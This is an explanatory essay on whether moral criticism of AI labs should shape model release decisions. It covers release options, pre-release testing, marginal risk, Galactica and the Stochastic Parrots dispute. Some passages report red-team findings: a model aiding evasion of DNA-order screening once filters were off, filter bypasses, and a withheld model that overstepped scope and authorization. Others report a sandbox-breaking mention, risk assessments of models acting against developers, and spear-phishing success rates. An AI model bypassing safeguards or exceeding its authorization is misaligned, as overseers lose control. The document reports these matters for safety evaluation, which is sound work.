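# Whether ethics-based criticism of AI labs should factor into release decisions for language models

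## How release decisions are made and what counts as ethics-based criticism

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The release decision is the developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a trained model available. OpenAI made such a decision when it released ChatGPT, as did Anthropic with Claude. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies also have far more powerful models that they have not released.

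Outsiders often try to influence the release decision through ethics-based criticism, which means condemning a model or its developer on moral grounds. For example, they may say that the model treats some groups worse than others, deceives people, or draws on writing whose authors never agreed to its use. People disagree about how a developer should respond. Some think the resulting backlash is a weak reason to hold a model back, and that only an assessment of the model's likely harms should count. Others answer that critics often have evidence the developer lacks, or that the people a model affects deserve a say.

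### The range of release options

A developer can do more than say yes or no. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the AI systems of 2018 to 2022 on a gradient of six levels, running from systems that nobody outside the company can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. With some levels merged and newer examples added, the gradient looks like this:

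| Option | Who can use the model | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | DeepMind's Gopher, when first announced | Yes |
| Restricted access | Organisations that pass a check | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, while the developer runs the model on its own servers |
| Public interface | Anyone, through a website, an app or an API | ChatGPT | Yes |
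| Staged release | More people, or larger versions of the model, at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only until a step hands over the weights |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | DeepSeek-R1 | No |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Staged release is a schedule with a review between steps, and it can end anywhere on the gradient.

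Withholding, in this debate, means either leaving a finished model unreleased or letting only a restricted group use it, so a company can withhold and release the same model at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for everybody, and Mythos is only for members of trusted access programmes. The company did the same with version 5.2 in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes a statement that Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from a different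 model, Opus.

Whether a developer can reverse a release decision depends on who holds the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. It has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain it for another purpose and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. The remaining control lies mostly with the platforms that distribute such models and the businesses that build on them, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

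In June 2026 Anthropic reversed a hosted release almost completely. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers found a way around their filters, and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended everyone's access to both models until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, the Austrian news site news.at reported in *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

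But reversing a release does nothing for people the model has already harmed. It also does not recover what others have copied. Some people train new models on Claude's outputs without permission, and those models would still exist after Claude was withdrawn. A restricted release can also unintentionally become an open one. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights twelve days later.

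Critics of open-weight models have very little time to influence a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the weights were published 264 days after the announcement for the largest version of GPT-2, eleven days after for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the same day for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Objections to gpt-oss raised after its announcement could therefore affect only later models.

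However, the permanence of a release doesn't determine how many people it reaches. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to run a system and find it usable. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A free chatbot may reach, and harm, many more people than published weights, even though its maker can shut it down and nobody can recall the weights.

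### From finished model to launch

OpenAI and Anthropic take broadly similar steps before a launch, and testing starts before staff may use the model. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. This evaluation comes before any internal use and checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Further tests measure what the model could do if someone misused it, for example in hacking or biology.

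Labs bring in outside testers next, often late and for a short time. SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, published the dates of its work on a later model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

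The testing in those three weeks led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio switched off the separate biology filters and asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1% of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. With the normal filters on, the model had never complied, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard, which matters when somebody gets past the filters or has permission to use the model without them.

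Labs develop safeguards during testing. These include filters, training the model to refuse forbidden requests, and tighter limits on accounts that look risky. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

The company then decides whether to release the model by comparing the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which test results require safeguards or block a release. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to passages quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI did not release the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it found fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according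 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

The last step is a public report, usually called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers bias, child safety and users' wellbeing as well as weapons and hacking, so developers already test for some of the problems ethicists raise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on launch day, and SecureBio's public summary followed two weeks later. By the time outsiders can read the evidence, the company has usually decided whether to release the model. Critics who want to influence that decision have to argue from older models, announcements or leaks.

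The sign-off is based on a risk assessment, a structured estimate of which harms a model could cause, how likely and severe they are, and how safeguards change them. Making these estimates takes a good deal of judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic assesses the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company describes how this could cause harm, then defends eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It rates the claims in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely" and lists ways it might be mistaken before giving an overall verdict.

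Marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If fraudsters can already get 100 convincing letters a day from free models, and a new model would raise that to 105, the marginal increase is five. The baseline changes whenever a rival publishes something. DeepSeek changed it in January 2025 by releasing R1, which put a capable reasoning model outside the control of any single American laboratory. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that this shortened whatever advantage such a laboratory could gain by withholding its own model.

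Reputational risk is the expected damage to the company's standing, as distinct from damage to other people. Either can occur without the other, since a model may endanger people without anyone noticing or embarrass the company with a harmless mistake.

### Three parts of one complaint

In an invented case, a company is about to launch a chatbot that advises tenants on their rights, and a tenants' charity publishes an open letter against it. The charity has tried an early version and says it misstates eviction deadlines more often when people write in imperfect English. The charity also says the company trained the chatbot on thousands of posts from the charity's advice forum without asking the tenants who wrote them. If the launch goes ahead, the charity will urge every city council to cancel its contracts with the company.

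The complaint about deadlines is a factual claim about harm, so the company can check it by asking the chatbot the same questions in polished and in broken English and counting the mistakes. If the charity is right, the company can fix the fault, or delay the launch until it has. Marginal risk also matters. If tenants now rely on a general chatbot that makes twice as many mistakes, launching the flawed chatbot might still leave them better off.

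The charity's objection to the use of the forum posts is a moral one, and it holds regardless of how much harm the chatbot does. Even if the chatbot made no mistakes and saved hundreds of homes, the tenants would still never have agreed to the use of their posts. Whether the company took the posts is a question of fact, but once everyone accepts that it did, further testing of the chatbot can't resolve the objection. The company can ask permission, pay, retrain without the posts, or argue that public posts are free for anyone to use. An estimate of likely harms has no obvious place for the objection or for any of these responses.

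The boycott is a form of pressure and belongs under reputational risk, because it would cost the company just as much if the charity were wrong about the deadlines. Backlash means the volume, hostility and cost of criticism, regardless of whether the criticism is correct.

The parts of a real complaint are usually hard to separate, and people can easily answer one part as if it were the whole. A company that announces it will not give in to a boycott has not addressed a complaint about eviction deadlines. A charity can also have a strong case about consent without having shown that the chatbot gives bad advice.

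### Who the critics are

Academic ethicists have produced the longest lists of concerns. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis et al., 2024) lists bias, privacy, false answers, malicious use and copyright, and says that developers often use marginalised people's data without consent or payment. It calls on developers to identify the people a system will affect before work begins, so that those people can help design it or object to it. They include people who never use the model themselves, such as migrants on whom someone else uses it.

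Campaigners and journalists bring criticism to a public audience. Mills's article in November 2026 drew on more than two dozen sources. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, in IBTimes UK, recorded that within the day the activist Melanie D'Arrigo was calling on the companies to "Pull the plug" and a member of Congress wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Unlike academics and campaigners, the employees know unreleased models at first hand, and many of them told Mills that they no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely. But they spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot easily check what they saw.

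Warnings of catastrophe, including human extinction, count as ethics-based criticism when they condemn a developer on moral grounds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, which gathered over 30,000 signatures. Other researchers criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while AI was already hurting people. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines the resulting picture of two hostile camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and finds it exaggerated but partly true. People disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and about whether to weigh everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, or to put those who bear the heaviest burdens first. But both camps blame competitive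 pressure, doubt that companies take ethics seriously and support many of the same policies. The name "Ethics" is also misleading, because concern for future people is a moral position too.

Some of this criticism is directed at withholding models. Solaiman describes one of the most prominent arguments for wider access, which is that closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies, mostly Western ones, whose staff rarely include the people most affected. The objection to withholding has a longer history among AI researchers. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which includes 42 interviews, portrays a field whose members expected one another to publish their software and resisted attempts to restrict it. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open weights for the most capable systems, acknowledges that open weights allow private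 use, independent audits and work on neglected languages.

In late 2026 a newer version of the objection appeared. If a model is too dangerous to release, why should its maker keep it? The Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked much the same question after Mills's article, and an Anthropic spokesperson had already partly conceded the point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the company shelved the invented chatbot, a second charity might protest on behalf of tenants who cannot afford a lawyer. A developer that withholds a model to avoid ethics-based criticism will probably face it from different critics.

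### Four questions of fact

Part of the dispute is about values, and evidence will not settle whether the forum's members should have a veto. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact.

- Do warnings prove accurate? If critics have often foreseen real harms, a new warning deserves weight before anyone has confirmed it.
- What does withholding achieve when others release? Holding a model back may prevent harm, or merely postpone it until a rival publishes something similar.
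- What do developers' own assessments miss? Outside criticism is worth most as evidence where internal tests are blind, and adds little where they already catch the problem.
- What does pressure do to companies? It could make them more careful, or more secretive, or simply better at public relations.

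## The view that backlash is a weak reason to withhold a model

People who hold this view think a company should decide whether to release a model by comparing the good and the harm the release is likely to do. They think the company can learn little about either from how angry the public is. They don't claim that AI is harmless or that its critics are always wrong. In the case of the tenants' chatbot, they would have the company count the wrong eviction deadlines as a harm and ignore the threatened boycott.

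### Three versions of the view

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, made a version of this argument when it defended its plan to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 and publish the weights. It called the safety concerns that people often raised about the plan reasonable, and answered them by weighing the risks against the benefits. It argued that researchers with little money need large models to study because some abilities appear only at large scale. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, also needs the weights. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so another model of that size seemed safe enough to examine. EleutherAI also expected withholding the model to achieve little, because it estimated that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the published paper, which showed others how simple such a model was to build.

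EleutherAI did set a limit, saying it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That limit depends on ignorance about the model, not on public reaction. The numbers are the weaker part of the case. EleutherAI gives no measurement to support its 99% figure, and the absence of a catastrophe does not rule out fraud or harassment.

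In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it within days amid heavy criticism. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that Galactica was a demo and a writing aid, much like driver assistance in a car, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). After the demo went offline, he wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?", as quoted in Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*.

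LeCun had not changed his mind two years later. *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) describes an exchange in which he told Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that Black's criticism had killed the model. He added that language models had not damaged scientific publishing as the critics had predicted. Black replied that LeCun had killed Galactica himself by advertising it as a tool that would write papers with relevant references, although it made references up.

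Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, took a milder position in his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He supported the Galactica team's research and asked for less vitriol towards them. But he would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo, perhaps with trials for a limited group, and he praised the team for withdrawing it quickly in response to criticism.

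### The five arguments

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Famous companies and novel products attract more criticism than obscure or familiar ones. Neither fame nor novelty shows how much harm a model does. | The volume of criticism is a poor guide to the severity of the harm. |
| People can point to somebody whom a released model has hurt. Nobody can point to the people a withheld model would have helped. | Public reaction makes withholding look better than it is. |
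| If a company gives way to any large outcry, whoever can raise one can stop a release. Raising one takes an audience, and doesn't take a good case. | A rule of giving way hands a veto to the loudest group. |
| Publishing a model's flaws gives critics material. Companies want to avoid criticism. | If criticism leads to withdrawal, companies will learn to hide flaws. |
| Outcry concentrates on what people can see. The cheapest way to end it is to change what they see. | Companies that give way will make cosmetic changes, and people will mistake these for safety. |

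All five arguments count against deferring to pressure, but only some of them also count against listening to what critics say.

### Volume and severity

Ng compared Galactica with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had also released in 2022, with few safeguards and, in Ng's view, little criticism. He attributed the difference partly to distrust of Meta because of its social networks' role in polarisation and disinformation.

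Ng also thought that Stable Diffusion had so far done little harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) later described how people used models derived from it to make pornographic images of real people without their consent. So the release that provoked less anger led to serious, documented harm, which gives the argument stronger support than Ng had when he wrote. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Galactica was not online long enough to do much damage.

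The volume of criticism carries some information about a company's reach and record. Large companies can put a product in front of far more people, and Ng thought it reasonable to hold them to a higher standard and to take their record into account. But a company can look up its own user numbers and record, so it doesn't need to estimate them from the number of angry posts.

A company that dismisses a loud response as poor evidence of danger also shouldn't treat a quiet one as good evidence of safety. The argument applies only to the volume of criticism, not its content. When a single researcher posts a test that anyone can repeat, the result is worth checking even if only a dozen people have read it.

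The point about unseen benefits is strongest for research. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that depended on open models. One found attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. Another simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that the safety filters on most closed models would have suppressed. If developers had withheld the open models, hardly anyone would have protested the loss of this research.

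The point is much weaker for a commercial chatbot. The company's sales forecasts and marketing make the benefits visible, while some of the harms stay hidden. For example, a tenant who misses a deadline may never find out that the chatbot got it wrong. The sensible response is to look for whatever is missing from the comparison of benefits and harms, and critics can often identify the hidden harms.

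### A veto for the loudest

LeCun's accusation that Black killed Galactica reflects a fear that a few prominent people can take a tool away from everyone else. A company that always gave in to backlash would also face contradictory demands. Some people want a chatbot to refuse to discuss sex, while others would call the refusal censorship and complain that teenagers had lost a source of sex education. The company would end up following whichever group was angrier at the time and ignoring people who had a good case but no audience.

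However, it was Meta that took down the Galactica demo, which Black had no power to do. His complaint also included a claim the company could check, that Galactica invented realistic-looking references. If Meta withdrew the demo because it checked and found he was right, he influenced the decision by being accurate, which is different from having a veto. The argument doesn't count against giving affected people a formal say either, since a company could choose whom to consult by how the model affects them.

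A lab that refuses to reward hostile criticism can easily start ignoring everything hostile critics say. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, which sympathises with AI ethicists' aims, argues that some prominent ethicists lost credibility by being hostile and ridiculing language models as useless, so outsiders also dismissed their well-founded complaints about discrimination and the use of people's work without consent. The essay quotes Kristian Lum, an algorithmic fairness researcher, who warned her own field against the "snake oil narrative", which anyone with a smartphone could disprove. Lum thought the models' real power made research into their harms more urgent.

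### Hidden flaws and cosmetic fixes

When a journalist objected to Galactica's output, LeCun told him to read the section on toxicity and bias in Meta's own paper, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* (2022). A member of the Galactica team, quoted by Willison (2023), said they had shared the model "warts and all" with disclaimers, and that journalists had then tried it on subjects outside its domain. A company could easily conclude from this that being open about a model's flaws brings no benefit.

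But the same team member admitted that eight overstretched people had released the demo without checks and "should have known better". Few people who try a website will see a warning on page 27 of a paper, particularly when the company's chief scientist is promising them papers with references and formulas. It also isn't clear that the journalists did anything wrong. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022) criticises LeCun for endorsing the claim that people like the AI critic Gary Marcus got the demo removed by abusing it. If a critic can make a public demo fail in an afternoon, ordinary users would soon have found the same problem.

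The argument about hidden flaws applies more broadly than the other four because it covers fair criticism as well as unfair. Suppose a careful outsider finds a serious fault in a company's published test results, and the company delays its launch to fix it. Publishing the results has still set the company back. Taken strictly, the argument counts against ever listening to critics who rely on a company's own disclosures. That goes too far, since there would be little point in disclosing a fault if nobody could act on it. It would be better to make hiding flaws more damaging to a company than disclosing them. For example, critics could judge a company more harshly for flaws it hid, or regulators could require every developer to publish the same tests.

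In its post, EleutherAI criticised cosmetic changes as "security theatre". It wrote that a large corporation can easily put a model behind a paid interface and claim credit for safety, while troll farms and social media algorithms go on doing more serious damage.

Some people whose main concern is AI catastrophe also object to the refusal messages and word filters in chatbots and image generators. A filter can hide an output without removing the model's ability to produce it. Companies often add filters to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment but describe them as protection for the user. Users who find the restrictions silly or politically slanted come to see all AI safety work, including research on controlling powerful systems, as prudishness. These critics propose that companies admit when a restriction exists to protect the company, and use different terms for reducing bias and preventing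 catastrophe.

There are good objections to this view. Filters prevent some real abuse, such as tricking an automated social media account into threatening people. A ban on fake pictures of real people protects people other than the user and the company. Learning how to make a model refuse reliably may also teach researchers something about controlling AI in general. The evidence of damage to the reputation of safety research consists largely of a few social media posts, and anyone could find as many saying the opposite.

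Critics can fairly call a company's response theatre when it changes only what people see and then stops. But a filter can be effective even when the model behind it has a fault, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers needed special access to find that fault, so the worry about theatre is a reason to let critics examine models more closely.

### Marginal risk in place of backlash

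Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail what should replace backlash as a reason to withhold a model. They measure the marginal risk of deliberate misuse of open-weight models, which is the risk beyond what closed models, older software or a web search already make possible. They adapted this method from computer security, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 still cites their paper.

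Phishing shows how the method works. A phishing message tricks someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing uses personal details to make the message convincing. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) warned that language models would let criminals spear phish on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues scored that paper on each of their six steps, and later experiments have filled in some of what it lacked.

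1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Hazell's answer was clear: fraudsters with little skill would leave the writing to a model. Using public information about British members of Parliament, Hazell generated personalised emails, and calculated that Claude could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours.

2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters sent personalised scams before chatbots existed, and some automation existed too. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which Seymour and Tully trained a neural network on social media posts to write such messages, with a reported success rate of 30–66%. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of how much damage spear phishing does overall.

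3. Examine the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter out phishing, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Hazell's paper says little about how well these filters work.

4. Estimate the marginal risk by comparing attacks with and without the model. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules. By the time of *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), automated emails had caught up. They achieved 54%, the same as emails from human experts, while ordinary scam emails achieved 12%. An expert fraudster would therefore gain no persuasiveness from the model, but would save a great deal of work, and the study estimates that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. A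 fraudster who could previously manage only ordinary scams would go from about 120 clicks per 1,000 emails to 540.

5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. The 2023 experiment found that language models were good at recognising phishing and sometimes beat humans at it, although they were often slightly less accurate. The 2024 study was more pessimistic, and concluded that the technology helps attackers far more than defenders.

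6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A click is not a stolen password, and a persuasive email does nothing if a filter stops it. The experiments also used models that are now two or three years old, so a company making a decision in late 2026 would need new ones.

Whether the figures justify a delay depends on the release. They might if the company's model would be the first to match an expert fraudster for a cent per email, because a delay would give email providers time to prepare. If several such models are already available, one more adds little risk. Hazell's demonstration used models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show what open weights would add. The developer of a hosted model can at least close a fraudster's account if it notices the fraud, but noticing may be difficult because a request for a friendly, personalised email looks like ordinary office work.

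Counting only the harm that each release adds can miss a large combined effect. If twenty companies release models in turn and each model increases fraud by 1%, every company can truthfully call its own contribution negligible, yet fraud ends up about 22% higher.

Kapoor and colleagues say the method is "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It can't weigh benefits against risks or assess dangers nobody has thought of, and it leaves out what would be lost by not releasing a model. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so a company would have to adapt it to deal with errors such as wrong eviction deadlines.

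People also disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven studies of different dangers and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. It doesn't show that open models have increased the risk, but it doesn't show that they haven't, either. Ng's letter suggests that a company in this position should do more testing first. EleutherAI would release a model of a familiar size and hold back only something unprecedented. Two people can therefore agree completely about backlash and still disagree about most releases, because they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

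### When the critics are right

A company can withdraw a model during an outcry without treating the backlash as a reason, as long as it would have done the same had it learned of the fault privately. If Meta would have taken Galactica down after a private report that the model invented references, then it acted on evidence it learned from angry posts.

Kapoor and colleagues found one warning that fully met their standard, a study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse by Thiel and colleagues (2023). Less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. But Thiel and colleagues showed that most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion and that people had disabled its watermarks. They also explained how large numbers of such images would burden the police and moderators who look for real victims. Their case was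 sound while the harm was still small, and it did not depend on anyone being angry.

Sexual images of adults made without their consent were already a bigger problem. EleutherAI had called language models a "Photoshop for text", meaning that society had coped with Photoshop without banning it, but the comparison was a poor fit for images. People had long used Photoshop to fake such pictures, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older methods. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models still added considerable risk, because people without technical skill could now make pictures of a specific person on a laptop or phone and easily remove any safeguards. Many of those responsible were ordinary people targeting someone they knew, which doesn't fit EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous 1% of people would do over 99% of the damage, though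 EleutherAI was writing about text.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, drew the same distinction for a wider audience in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*. They had found very little evidence that open language models helped criminals more than closed ones, but open image and voice generators had already shown significant risk. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed the problem, but nobody could do the same for an open model.

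Even so, they recommended acting against the websites that spread the images rather than restricting model releases, since image generators were already cheap and widespread. A company or government can therefore agree with a criticism without accepting the critic's remedy. But a developer that had not yet published its weights could conclude from the same evidence that it should keep its image generator behind an interface, where it could still fix problems.

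These findings also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of attackers finding security holes in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. No developer could rely on that judgement for a model as strong at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. A critic who warned about AI hacking in 2024 may have lacked the evidence then, but the same warning would deserve a new hearing two years later.

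## The view that criticism should count, as evidence and as a claim of those affected

There are two separate reasons to let criticism influence a release decision. Critics may know something about a model that its developer doesn't, and the developer may owe a say to the people the model affects, even if they have no special knowledge of it. A company that listens to critics only for their evidence can stop listening to those who are usually wrong. But if affected people are owed a say, they keep it even when they are usually wrong, just as people keep the right to vote after making bad predictions.

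### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The best-known academic criticism of language models came partly from inside a company that makes them. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team when they wrote the first draft. They drew on earlier findings about models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, rather than running new experiments, and argued that developers were building ever larger models without thinking enough about the consequences.

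Much of the paper is about training data. Even a huge collection of web pages doesn't represent everybody, because each step of the collection leaves people out. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering removes more people. One dataset, which Google used for a model with over a trillion parameters, excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words relate to sex, so the filter probably removed many pages that LGBTQ people had written about their own lives. A model trained on the remaining pages learns the prejudices of the people who wrote most of them.

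Bender and Gebru's team also doubted that testing would find all these prejudices. The software that testers often use to score how toxic a text is sometimes gives a sentence a worse score merely because it mentions a marginalised group. Testers also have to know which groups to check. A test built around American ideas of race and gender could miss prejudice about caste, for example. These limits are a good reason to expect outsiders to find problems that a company's own staff overlook.

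"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may trust text that no one is accountable for. In one case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper warns that longer and more fluent translations could make such errors harder to spot. It also describes how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented supporters, so that a new recruit would think many others shared their views.

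These warnings don't depend on whether language models understand anything, which people still dispute. A fluent mistranslation can get someone arrested either way. The paper's emphasis on size is harder to defend. Larger models use more energy to train and are more likely to reveal personal information from their training data, but a small model trained on the same web pages would learn many of the same stereotypes. The evidence therefore supports choosing data carefully more strongly than limiting size.

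Bender and colleagues didn't ask any company to withhold a finished model. Most of their recommendations apply before training starts:

- Estimate what the model will cost in money and energy, and who will bear the environmental damage.
- Set aside a budget for documenting the training data, and collect no more than that budget covers.
- Hold a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes.
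- Consult the people who will use the system and those whom other people's use of it will affect.

They wanted all this done early because researchers committed to a project are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm. By launch day a company can't choose a smaller dataset without retraining the model, so it has to delay, restrict the model's use, or release it anyway. The paper sets a stricter standard for systems that imitate people, which is that developers should understand the effects of such systems well enough to block foreseeable harm. To meet it, a company would probably have to postpone a launch sometimes.

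### The dispute at Google

Google's managers objected to the draft in November 2020. Gebru described what happened in an email to colleagues, which the newsletter Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the draft, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then a manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, identifies this manager as Megan Kacholia. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. She eventually learned that her own manager could read her a confidential document of objections, but she couldn't know who had written it.

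Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, gave the company's side in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper and that the team had shared this one a day before the deadline. He said the reviewers found that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone the managers had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. In her email, she went beyond the paper, accusing Google of silencing Black staff and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them.

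MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru's draft paper discussed some of the research on smaller models and on measuring bias, and argued that this research did not go far enough. Fortune (2021) reported that Gebru's former co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, announced in February 2021 that Google had fired her too.

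Dean had a point about the paper's treatment of energy. The paper repeated an earlier estimate that one project at Google, a search for a better model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. MIT Technology Review had told its readers to treat such figures as minimums. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), whose authors included Dean, found the 284-tonne estimate about 18.7 times too high, because the earlier researchers had assumed that Google ran every trial on a large model when it had used a small one. Accounting for Google's actual hardware and data centre reduced the figure about fivefold more, to roughly three tonnes.

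But the error originated in someone else's paper, and this correction appeared in April 2021, months after the dispute. The error has no bearing on the claims about training data. Google could have asked for a revised section on energy and accepted the rest. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes the published paper as so uncontroversial that it is hard to see why approving it would have been a problem for Google. The post quotes Simonite's report that Dean had earlier told Gebru he would learn from reading the paper. It also cautions that Simonite seemed to rely mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side of the story. Nobody has publicly established who decided to block the paper or why.

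The dispute matters for the argument about evidence because companies employ many of the people best placed to find problems in their models. Four of the paper's six original authors worked at Google, and Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to name the others for fear of repercussions. She could speak freely because she had a tenured university post. If employees need permission to publish criticism, outsiders can infer little about a model's safety from a lack of it.

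Two years later, Alex Hanna, who had worked on Google's ethics team, called the paper "pretty prescient" in Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future*. *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, claims that many of the harms in the paper had occurred. Both Hanna and DAIR were judging the work of colleagues. Bender said she hadn't necessarily foreseen that companies would put language models into search engines, and Mitchell said she hadn't foreseen how popular the models would be with the public. But the mistake Google's chatbot Bard made in a 2023 promotional video was the kind of plausible error they had described. They predicted the models' faults better than the products that would use them, and a company could have used such a warning to decide what to test.

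### What people at the margins notice

In their 2022 Wired article *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, Birhane and Raji argued that the people AI systems most often fail are experts at vetting them because of their own experience. They also rejected the idea that critics are hostile to progress and described criticism as a service to the people who build the models.

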